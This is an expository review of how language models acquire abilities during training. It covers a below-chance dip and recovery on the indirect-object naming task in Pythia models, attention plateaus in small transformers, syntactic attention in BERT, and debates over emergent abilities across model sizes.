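In the image task, a network acquired a useful strategy and later lost it. Language models learning to choose between two names first develop a harmful tendency, so for a while they favour the wrong name more often than random guessing would. They recover as another computation develops. Dahiya and Blondin tested the dip and the recovery separately and found one cause of each.

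### The task and the finished circuit

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. A simple rule gives the answer: list the names so far, discard any that has appeared twice, and output the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. It prefers the right name on 99.3 per cent of prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The circuit has 26 attention heads and three main steps:

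1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by a different route.

2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) bring this information to the last position, where it steers the next heads' attention away from "John".

3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

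When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, leaving the MLP blocks intact, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. With the worst sets removed, the logit differences of the two were 3.09 apart, so the full model must have other ways of doing the task. Variengien later reported a stricter test that preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and the model kept just 22 per cent of its logit difference. He still thought the circuit was one of the best short descriptions available, but concluded that many other paths matter.

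Pythia models use a similar algorithm, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In the 160-million-parameter model, induction heads detect the repetition without any duplicate-token heads, and copy-suppression heads contribute to the last step. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified these heads in *Copy Suppression*. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model would otherwise be likely to repeat, and makes that word less likely. A fully trained Pythia model can therefore avoid "John" in two ways, by directing attention away from the name and by lowering its score.

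### A wrong preference while the loss falls

Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor, and the last checkpoint the mature one. The 160-million-parameter model reaches its floor at step 2,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens, when it favours the right name on 31.7 per cent of prompts. The floor is 29.3 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model, also at step 2,000, and 36.3 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model, at step 1,000. The 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout, to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

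These accuracies compare only the two names. Where the 160M model's accuracy is lowest, the repeated name has a mean probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, and on 98.7 per cent of prompts the most likely next token is neither name. The dip is a reversal in which of the two names the model rates as more likely, at a stage when it would rarely write either.

The reversal is easy to reproduce. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine further runs of the 160M model that varied the random seed, the order of the training data or the starting parameters. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, to between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent, averaging 27.7. In the original model, accuracy was 34.2 per cent on new sentences with new names. On 34 hand-written prompts with varied syntax, it was 2.9 per cent. To check that they had not exaggerated the dip by picking the worst checkpoint, they chose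 the lowest-scoring checkpoint with one set of names and measured its accuracy with another, and arrived at the same checkpoint.

### The state at the repeated name

To find where in the prompt the harmful information was, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the state from a prompt in which no name repeats, such as "Mary and John … Alice gave a drink to". In a second version, they replaced it with a random vector of the same length. They then made the random replacement at three other positions. The table gives the change in the logit difference, where a positive change is a shift towards the correct name.

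| State replaced in the 160M model | At the floor | At maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name, from the other prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention, random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name, random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Correct name, random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first mention, random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

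At the lowest point of the dip, the first replacement raises the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model prefers the right name on average. In the mature model, the same replacement lowers it from +3.790 to −0.333. Information at the second mention therefore pushes the model towards the wrong name early in training, but later the model needs it to prefer the right one.

The random vector carries no name but has nearly the same effect, so the patch did not help at the floor by bringing in "Alice". Patching at any of the other positions does not help at one checkpoint and harm at the other, so the change of sign is not a general result of damaging the prompt. But both versions of the patch replace everything in the chosen layers at the second mention, so they cannot show which information did the harm.

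An earlier workshop version, *Detection Without Suppression*, reported almost the same two effects, +0.94 and −4.13, and an effect of exactly 0.000 for a patch at another position. If that position was earlier in the sentence, the effect had to be zero, because the two prompts are identical up to the second mention. The random replacements in the later paper are a stricter control.

The workshop version also showed that the model has the information it needs during the dip. Using the model's state at the second mention, a linear classifier correctly classified the name as a repeat or not with 99 per cent accuracy, but the same test gave about 89 per cent even on a network with random starting weights. In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin took the 160M model's state at the floor and subtracted the direction that such a classifier uses. The more of it they removed, the worse the model did,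 with accuracy falling as low as 23.0 per cent, so this direction is not what causes the wrong preference.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the cause among the attention heads. They replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement raised both the correct name's probability and its lead over the two wrong candidates (the repeated name and an unrelated third name). They then tested the selected heads on separate prompts, replacing all their outputs at once with their averages over prompts without a repeated name. In a further test, they replaced only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using the values from a prompt with a different name there.

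| Model | Heads in the set | Logit difference, outputs averaged | Repeated name's logit, source changed | Substituted name's logit, source changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, their own run | 12 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 160M, released | 21 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 410M | 17 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

Averaging these heads' outputs improved the preference in every model, so the heads had been weakening it. An intervention could lower "John", the repeated name, just by making a third name more likely, so the improvement also has to hold against other names. The correct name's lead over both wrong candidates grew in all four models, but the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero only for the released 160M and 410M models.

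Even though the set was chosen for being harmful, its effect could come from some property common to heads that attend to names. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets for each of the two 160M models, matching every chosen head with another in the same layer that had similar attention and output. In the released model, the chosen set improved the logit difference on these prompts by 1.092, compared with 0.056 for the best control set. In their own run, the improvements were 0.319 and 0.316, so the evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen heads is much weaker there.

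Replacing the name in the values the heads read from the first mention moved support from the repeated name to the substituted one in all four models. This is good evidence that the heads copy the name they read, because the substitution would not have redirected them if they simply boosted whichever name had appeared twice.

In the released 160M model, two mentions of a name raised its logit by about 1.05 less than the sum of what each mention does alone. The increase was also less than the sum in the other three models. The model might also detect the match between the two mentions and give the repeated name an extra boost, but then the increase should be larger than the sum.

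Some of these heads seem to become useful later. Four of the 21 heads in the released 160M model also appear in the finished circuit listed by *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), two as name movers and two as induction heads. Dahiya and Blondin found that the 21 heads together eventually change from harmful to helpful in this model. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so its copying may start to help once other heads direct its attention to the right name. Dahiya and Blondin did not test this explanation.

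### The head that develops later

To find what changes during the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the finished models with an average and selected the head whose replacement harmed performance the most. In the 160M model this is a head in layer 8. They then traced this head back through training, recording how strongly it attends from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name, and how far its output points towards that name. A negative value in the last column means the output lowers that name's logit.

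| Step | Attention to the second mention | Output towards the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The head is almost inactive when accuracy is lowest and strongly active one checkpoint later, as accuracy recovers. The released checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the head or accuracy changed first. In Dahiya and Blondin's own run, which has more frequent checkpoints, copying was measurably harmful by step 1,800, and accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. A set of 15 suppressing heads did not become reliably helpful until step 6,000.

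In the workshop version, S-inhibition heads as a group showed a similar delay. They eventually contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers did, but had no large measurable effect during the dip. In GPT-2 small, such heads steer the name movers' attention, whereas the head in the table also lowers the repeated name's score directly. Replacing this head's output removes both effects, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

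### How much one head repairs

These measurements only show that the head becomes active around the time of the recovery. The parameter transplant described earlier tests whether what it had learned could cause the recovery. For the 160M model, the share of the gap it closes is:

(0.849 − (−0.753)) / (3.790 − (−0.753)) = 1.602 / 4.543 = 35.3 per cent

| Model | Floor | Floor with transplant | Mature | Gap closed | Accuracy with transplant |
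|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

A single head is enough to lift each model above chance. In the earlier controls, transplanting eight other heads and amplifying the immature one had little effect. In another control, Dahiya and Blondin inserted the head's mature output instead of its parameters. This raised the 160M model's logit difference by 0.583, while the output of another head of similar size raised it by 0.013.

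The transplanted head improved the answer even though its input came from the early network. The early layers must therefore already have carried enough information to tell the names apart, as the classifier in the workshop version suggested, but the early model had no head that could use it.

The rest of the gap must come from other components. In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the eight heads that contribute most to the correct name, which raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent. The split of credit between the suppressing head (67.9 percentage points) and the other eight (20.2) might have been different if the researchers had added the heads in another order.

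One also cannot add the copying result to the transplant result. In the released 160M model, removing the copying heads' specific contribution gained 0.804 and transplanting the suppressing head gained 1.602. Their sum would be 2.406, or 53 per cent of the gap. But the two experiments used different prompts, and one removed part of the early model's computation while the other supplied part of the late model's. Their effects probably also overlap, because the suppressing head lowers the score that copying raises and so might have less effect once copying is removed. Dahiya and Blondin did not report an experiment that combined the two.

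Self-repair would in any case make it hard to add up effects measured one head at a time. Rushing (2024) measured self-repair in these same three Pythia models and found that its size varies from head to head. The experiments therefore establish a cause of the dip and a cause of the recovery, but they do not divide the change of 4.543 into separate contributions. Such a division would also have to include the heads that promote the correct name, the MLP blocks, and any change in the copying heads themselves.

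### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first, but they investigated whether the training data might be the reason. They trained small transformers from scratch on Wikipedia text, mixing in sentences from the naming task at different rates. They then tested the models on names that had not appeared in the added sentences.

| Share of training sequences from the task | Dip below chance, then recovery | Final accuracy in the main run |
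|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | Yes | 90.3% |
| 15% | Yes | 91.0% |
| 30% | No | 75.7% |

The dip and recovery appeared in all three runs at both 5 and 15 per cent. A model can learn the task without a temporary dip if examples are common enough, although at 30 per cent it applied the rule less reliably to new names.

They also designed a symbolic task with no language in it. Each example had three symbols, and the right answer was usually a copy of the last one. When the first and last symbols matched, the right answer was the middle one. These exceptions made up 2 to 10 per cent of the training data. All ten networks fell below chance on the exceptions, and in nine of them changing the repeated symbol went from helpful to harmful. Chance is only 1 or 2 per cent here, so the fall is small in absolute terms, but the result shows that a common copying rule with a rare exception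 can be enough to produce both effects.

Ordinary text may contain a similar imbalance, since repeating an earlier name is often a good guess. But two further models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on web text alone reproduced only half the pattern. The state at the second mention was harmful at nearly every checkpoint, and neither model developed a strong preference for the right name. Testing whether suppression depends on copying would require delaying copying during training and checking whether suppression is delayed too.

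### Other models and tasks

Other models provide more evidence about the order of events than about which heads are responsible. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 32.3 and 42.0 per cent respectively at step 2,000. Replacing the state at the second mention of the repeated name helped at that step but did harm in the mature models. In two GPT-2 models that a Stanford project had trained independently, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. At step 1,500 this improved the logit difference by 1.123 and 1.472. Replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name, which was a different head in each model, changed the logit difference by only about −0.002 in both. In the mature models, both replacements did substantial damage.

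The early effect was much smaller in OLMo, an openly released model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy at the early checkpoint was 43.7 per cent, and replacing the state at the second mention improved the logit difference by 0.045, whereas the same replacement reduced it by 5.137 at maturity. The effect does change sign, but there was little early harm to explain, and Dahiya and Blondin did not test OLMo for copying heads.

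Dahiya and Blondin found a related reversal in the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 23. Its score is the probability it gives to numbers above 23 minus the probability it gives to 23 and below. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at "23" with the state from a prompt with a different starting year. At step 1,000, this raised the score by 0.082, 0.097 and 0.319 in the 160M, 410M and 1B models. At maturity, it lowered the score by 0.737, 0.667 and 0.733.

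Copying could explain the early harm, because a model that repeats "23" answers wrongly, but the researchers did not look for the heads involved. The harm did not always push accuracy below chance. At step 1,000, accuracy was 32.0 per cent in the 160M model and 26.7 per cent in the 1B model, but 55.3 per cent in the 410M model.

Accuracy dipped further in a test of factual recall, in which the model read the capitals of two countries and then had to name the first again. Accuracy fell from 56.7 per cent at step 512 to 8.3 per cent at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7 per cent by the end of training. A head that suppresses the competing answer in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether copying caused the fall. Subject-verb agreement showed no reversal. Replacing the model's state at a distracting noun, such as a plural between a singular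 subject and its verb, improved the score by about 0.02 both early and late in training.

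## Abrupt gains when language models learn where to attend

The naming task recovered as one attention head began to attend to the repeated name. In several other cases, an ability appears abruptly once the network attends to the right tokens. Researchers can shorten or remove the delay by giving the network finished attention weights, but they know much less about why networks take so long to learn those weights.

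### Inside the plateau of a small transformer

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers and outputs 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later output adds two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, so an input beginning 3, 5, 16 gives 3, 8, 4. To produce each output, the network has to attend to the one or two inputs it depends on. Every training step used 256 new examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorise, and the plateau is therefore a case of abrupt learning rather than grokking.

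The network had one layer and one attention head. It soon learned to copy the first number, but got most of the others wrong and began to repeat itself. After about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs matched the next one. Its hidden states at different positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Neither pattern was present before training. Repetition seems easy for a transformer to learn, because the loss did not plateau on a task in which every output repeats the first input.

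Meanwhile, attention was improving. Gopalani and Hu measured this with a simple ratio:

attention progress = size of the attention weights at the correct positions / size of all the attention weights

This ratio climbed gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. To test whether attention was holding the network back, the researchers altered the attention during training, then tried supplying other parts of the network already trained.

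| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct attention weights multiplied by 10 from the start | Faster learning, with similarity peaking briefly at about 0.6 |
| Correct attention weights multiplied by 0.5 or 0.2 | Longer plateau, with more repetition |
| Finished embeddings, queries and keys | No significant plateau, with similarity up to about 0.45 |
| The same, plus finished values and head output weights | Slightly faster still, with similarity up to about 0.15 |
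| Finished MLP block | Plateau remains |
| Finished embeddings and output layer | Plateau remains |

The last two rows show that a head start on just any part of the network is not enough. Once attention was in place, the network learned the rest quickly. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention instead of the usual softmax attention because earlier work had blamed such plateaus on the softmax shrinking the gradients. The plateau still appeared, but it was shorter than with softmax. They do not know why the attention pattern is slow to learn.

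Some of the same symptoms appear in language models. Gopalani and Hu had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These parallels are limited to outputs and hidden states. Gopalani and Hu did not alter attention in the language models, so the results do not show that slow learning of attention causes the repetition in them.

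### Later attention in an earlier language model

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to give a model, but researchers can take one from later in the same training run. Baherwani and colleagues did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten runs from different random seeds at each size.

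The researchers tested each ability on a single prompt. One prompt gives a string of digits ending in 8 9, then repeats the string without the final 9, so the next token should be 9. The others involve repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and the naming task. A run counts as having an ability if the model gives the correct token the highest probability at the last checkpoint. The researchers used binary search to find when the ability appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle, discarded the half of the run that could not contain the change, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model that gets the answer right continues to get it right, which they report is the case. They dated the ability to the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

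Models of the same size acquired the ability at quite different times in training, and some of the smaller models never did. In each run where the ability appeared, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The researchers then asked whether changes in attention could account for the rise. A head's output is its attention weights multiplied by its values, the vectors it copies from each position. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt, stored the attention weights of one head, and put those weights into the same head of the earlier checkpoint:

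patched output = later attention weights × earlier values

Everything after the patched head ran normally with the earlier parameters. Baherwani and colleagues repeated this for every head, ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the right token, and kept the top 16. Patching these heads together recovered most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more of it. They do not give an average percentage across runs, so one cannot compare this result with the share of the gap that a single transplanted head closed on the naming task.

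Some of the selected heads are easy to interpret. On the repeated digits, one head changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token, another came to attend to the token that the model should copy, and the model needed both heads. On the naming task, one head had attended mostly to "John", the wrong answer, from the last position, and it shifted almost all of that attention to "Mary".

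### Drops in loss that correspond to single rows

The same researchers designed a task with a known answer to study this kind of learning. It uses parity, which is 0 if a set of bits contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. The network maps 16 random input bits to 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. If one output depends on the second, seventh and eleventh bits, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. The choices form a table with one row for each output, one column for each input, and a 1 wherever the output uses that input.

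A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in stages, with its loss alternating between plateaus and sudden drops. When the researchers separated the loss by output bit, they found that at each drop the model went from guessing one bit, corresponding to one row of the table, to predicting it correctly. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to focusing on the inputs in a single row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

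They then added a constant to the attention scores of the correct inputs before the softmax:

biased score = ordinary score + c × (1 if the table marks this input, 0 if not)

With this bias, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depends on eight bits, the ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. The biased network learned it in under 1,000, so the rest of the computation was evidently easy to learn.

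Longer inputs made the patterns harder to find. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any table, but with 32 it almost always failed to learn the table within 10,000 steps unless each output used one bit or all of them. Tables were hardest to learn when each output used an intermediate number of bits, which is also when there are the most possible patterns. For example, 16 bits contain 560 sets of three and 12,870 sets of eight. Networks with more heads did better, perhaps because each head searches separately.

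However, parity may exaggerate how suddenly attention develops. If the bits are random, knowing two of the three relevant ones doesn't help predict the answer, so a head that finds only two doesn't improve the model's predictions by itself. In text, a model that attends to only one of two useful words will usually predict a little better than before. The parity task also has fixed positions for the relevant inputs, whereas an induction head has to find its target from the content of the text. Baherwani and colleagues caution that attention patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

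### What the patches leave open

The researchers chose heads for their effect on a prompt and then tested them on that same prompt, so some of the recovery in the language-model result may be due to luck in the selection. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this on the naming task by testing their copying heads on separate prompts. Baherwani and colleagues did check whether different copying prompts led to the same heads in seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model. Of the 16 heads chosen for one prompt, about six on average were also among the 16 for another, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overlap in individual runs ranged from two to ten heads. The sets clearly have something in common, but many of the heads in each are specific to its prompt.

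The ranking also leaves out some heads that had large effects. At early checkpoints, many of the highest-ranked heads were becoming attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of what it is. The researchers discarded any head whose attention to the first token had risen from every position, because they wanted to focus on heads they could interpret. This filtering makes it less surprising that the remaining heads show readable patterns.

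Abruptness is hard to judge because consecutive checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Probability, although a continuous score, can also make a steady change look like a jump. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the right one's logit lead rises steadily from −6 to +6 over six checkpoint intervals. Its probability rises from 0.2 per cent to 99.8 per cent, but 76 percentage points of that rise fall in the middle two intervals.

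The patched attention weights can already contain the answer, because the later network computed them using all its earlier layers. If a head puts nearly all its attention on "Mary", the early network only has to copy that name. As with an activation graft, the early network could use the later attention but may not have been able to produce it. Transplanting the later query and key parameters would test that. Neither experiment would explain why training had not produced the pattern sooner.

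### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on attention while training BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, if "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

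They measured this syntactic attention by how accurately the heads' attention identified the word that each word depends on in a parsed sentence. For grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences in which the model should find the grammatical one more probable. They dated each change by the sharpest upward bend in its curve f:

break = the step t at which [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest

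For example, if a score is 50, 51 and 60 at three successive measurements, it rises by 1 and then by 9, so the bend at the middle measurement is 9 − 1 = 8. In all three training runs, syntactic attention rose abruptly first, at the start of a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Grammatical ability rose abruptly later in the same fall.

Chen and colleagues then changed the training objective:

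new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (total attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The results after 100,000 steps include scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the models received further training.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
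| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither break clearly appeared, and grammatical ability ended up lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the suppressed model still scored 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also affects more than syntax. A word's grammatical neighbours are often the most informative words in the sentence, so a model kept from attending to them loses that information whether or not it uses them as syntax. Encouraging syntactic attention throughout training left the BLiMP score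 unchanged and made everything else worse.

The suppressed model also improved abruptly, at around step 6,000, before the usual rise in syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a competing strategy that syntactic attention normally holds back. Brief suppression seems to let the model benefit from both, although the gain in the last row is small and was no longer significant with longer training. When suppression lasted until well after the other strategy appeared, syntactic attention never made its usual jump. Lifting the penalty while the other strategy was emerging produced worse models on every measure than lifting it before or after.

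### Recall circuits before facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar order of events when a language model learns facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording of these attributes varied. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so memorizing whole sentences would not help.

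The model first learned how common each attribute value was. A model that has learned only this has a loss equal to the entropy of the values (ln 200, or about 5.3, if people were spread evenly over 200 invented employers). The loss stayed at the entropy for a while, then fell as the model began to connect attributes with individuals. Doubling the number of people nearly doubled the length of the plateau.

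One explanation for the plateau is statistical, that the model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. Zucchet and colleagues tested another explanation, that attention slows learning. They saved checkpoints from one run, then trained new models from scratch using the attention weights of a saved checkpoint in place of their own. Models that used weights from after the plateau had no plateau. These models had just as many people to learn about, so the statistical explanation cannot be enough alone. Most of the improvement in the attention weights came during the plateau, while the loss stayed flat.

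Zucchet and colleagues explain the connection by tracing how errors travel back through the network. To predict that someone lives in Cairo, the model has to bring information from the end of the person's name, where MLP blocks can store facts about them. The training signal travels back through the same attention weights, so if the model barely attends to the name, those blocks receive hardly any signal about what to store. Attention to the name increased during the plateau, as this explanation requires.

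Attention got worse before it got better. Weights from steps 500 and 1,000 made learning slower than weights from an untrained network did. At that stage the model was still learning general frequencies, for which it needed to know whether the sentence was about a city or an employer but not whom it was about, and it attended less to names. As with early copying on the naming task, what helped at first was in the way later.

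The plateau also depended on the training data. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then took longer to learn about the rare ones. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone avoided this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge at the end. The three stages appeared even when the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which passes information along the text one token at a time. The bottleneck may therefore be learning to move the right information between positions, whether or not the network uses attention to do it.

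### A German circuit that formed without a jump

Internal structure does not always form just before a sudden gain. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that is active on German text. This neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens. It also activates neurons in later layers that complete common three-token German sequences, and these later neurons stay inactive when the German neuron is off.

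Both parts of this circuit appeared early. The model learned to complete the sequences around the tenth released checkpoint, within about the first 1,000 steps, and the German neuron became a good detector of German at nearly the same time. But the model did not yet depend on the neuron to complete the sequences. The researchers replaced the neuron's activation with its average on English text and measured the loss on German. This raised the loss by 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20, about 10,000 steps into training, and by more than 10 per cent at checkpoint 100, about 90,000 steps in. The dependence grew gradually, with no matching improvement in the model's predictions of these sequences.

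Ablating the neuron only in the finished model would wrongly suggest that the model learned to complete these sequences because the neuron appeared. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences that rely heavily on the neuron, so the result may not hold for German text in general. They suspect the connection stops the later neurons from responding to text in other languages.

This case also complicates a popular explanation of how sharp and smooth learning fit together. Barez and colleagues describe the quantisation model of neural scaling, in which a language model learns many small skills, each possibly in a jump, and the total loss falls smoothly because some skills are useful more often than others. The parity task works this way on a small scale, with rows in place of skills. The German circuit does not seem to, although Quirke and colleagues do not claim that it refutes the quantisation model.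 A circuit may form without a jump if it reorganises what a model can already do. Even the early jump in German is open to doubt, because it happened while Pythia's learning rate was still rising from zero and the model's predictions of English were also improving sharply.

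## Jumps and U-shaped curves across model sizes

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly from one model size to the next. Each point on a curve of performance against model size is a separately trained network. Researchers have mostly explained the shapes of these curves by how answers are scored, how much training runs differ by chance, and which questions are averaged together.

### The claim and the reply

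*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 topics, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored clearly above chance. GPT-3 stayed at chance on a test of word meaning even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested trying a different architecture. PaLM, which has a similar design, later scored above chance on that test at 540 billion.

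In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

exact-match rate = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For ten-token answers, the two scores look very different:

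| Probability that each token is right | Exact-match rate | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the second row and the last, token accuracy rises by 15 percentage points and exact match by 49. A model with a token accuracy of 0.50 would probably answer none of 100 test questions correctly, so it would seem to lack the ability.

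Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. If there are two options and the probability p of the right one rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. The squared error, (1 − p)², falls only from 0.27 to 0.23. However, the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens, and the improvement with size became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, used exact match or multiple-choice scoring. They also produced a similar jump in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

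The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. If all the errors fell in the same fifth of the answers, a token accuracy of 0.80 would give an exact-match rate of 0.80 instead of 0.11. The formula shows how scoring can produce a jump, but predicting a model's exact-match rate also requires knowing how its errors cluster.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Their figure of 92 per cent describes where researchers had reported jumps and doesn't measure how many of those jumps disappear under a different score.

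Some jumps remain even when performance is measured with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, and plotted performance against the loss on ordinary text instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and a squared-error score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models by squared error. The curve for a set of Persian questions became smooth, but the curves for MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems still rose sharply.

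The choice of score therefore explains only some jumps. A steady change in the logits can produce a jump even in a continuous score.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most studies of model size train one network at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

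An invented example shows how this can happen. Every failed run scores 5 per cent and every successful run scores 95 per cent, whatever the network's size. The last two columns show what two researchers might find if each trained one network per size.

| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Average of all runs | Most common score | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
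| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 45.5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 54.5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 70% | 68% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both researchers would report a sudden jump, but at different sizes. With these probabilities, about 40 per cent of such series would show a single clean jump, and most of the others would go up and down. Averaging a few runs doesn't solve the problem. With three runs per size, there is about a one in seven chance that the average rises from 5 per cent at size 2 to 65 per cent or more at size 3, even though the true average rises by only 13.5 points.

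Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the population of runs. None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. Successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size could easily miss these early successes and conclude that the task requires a larger network than it does.

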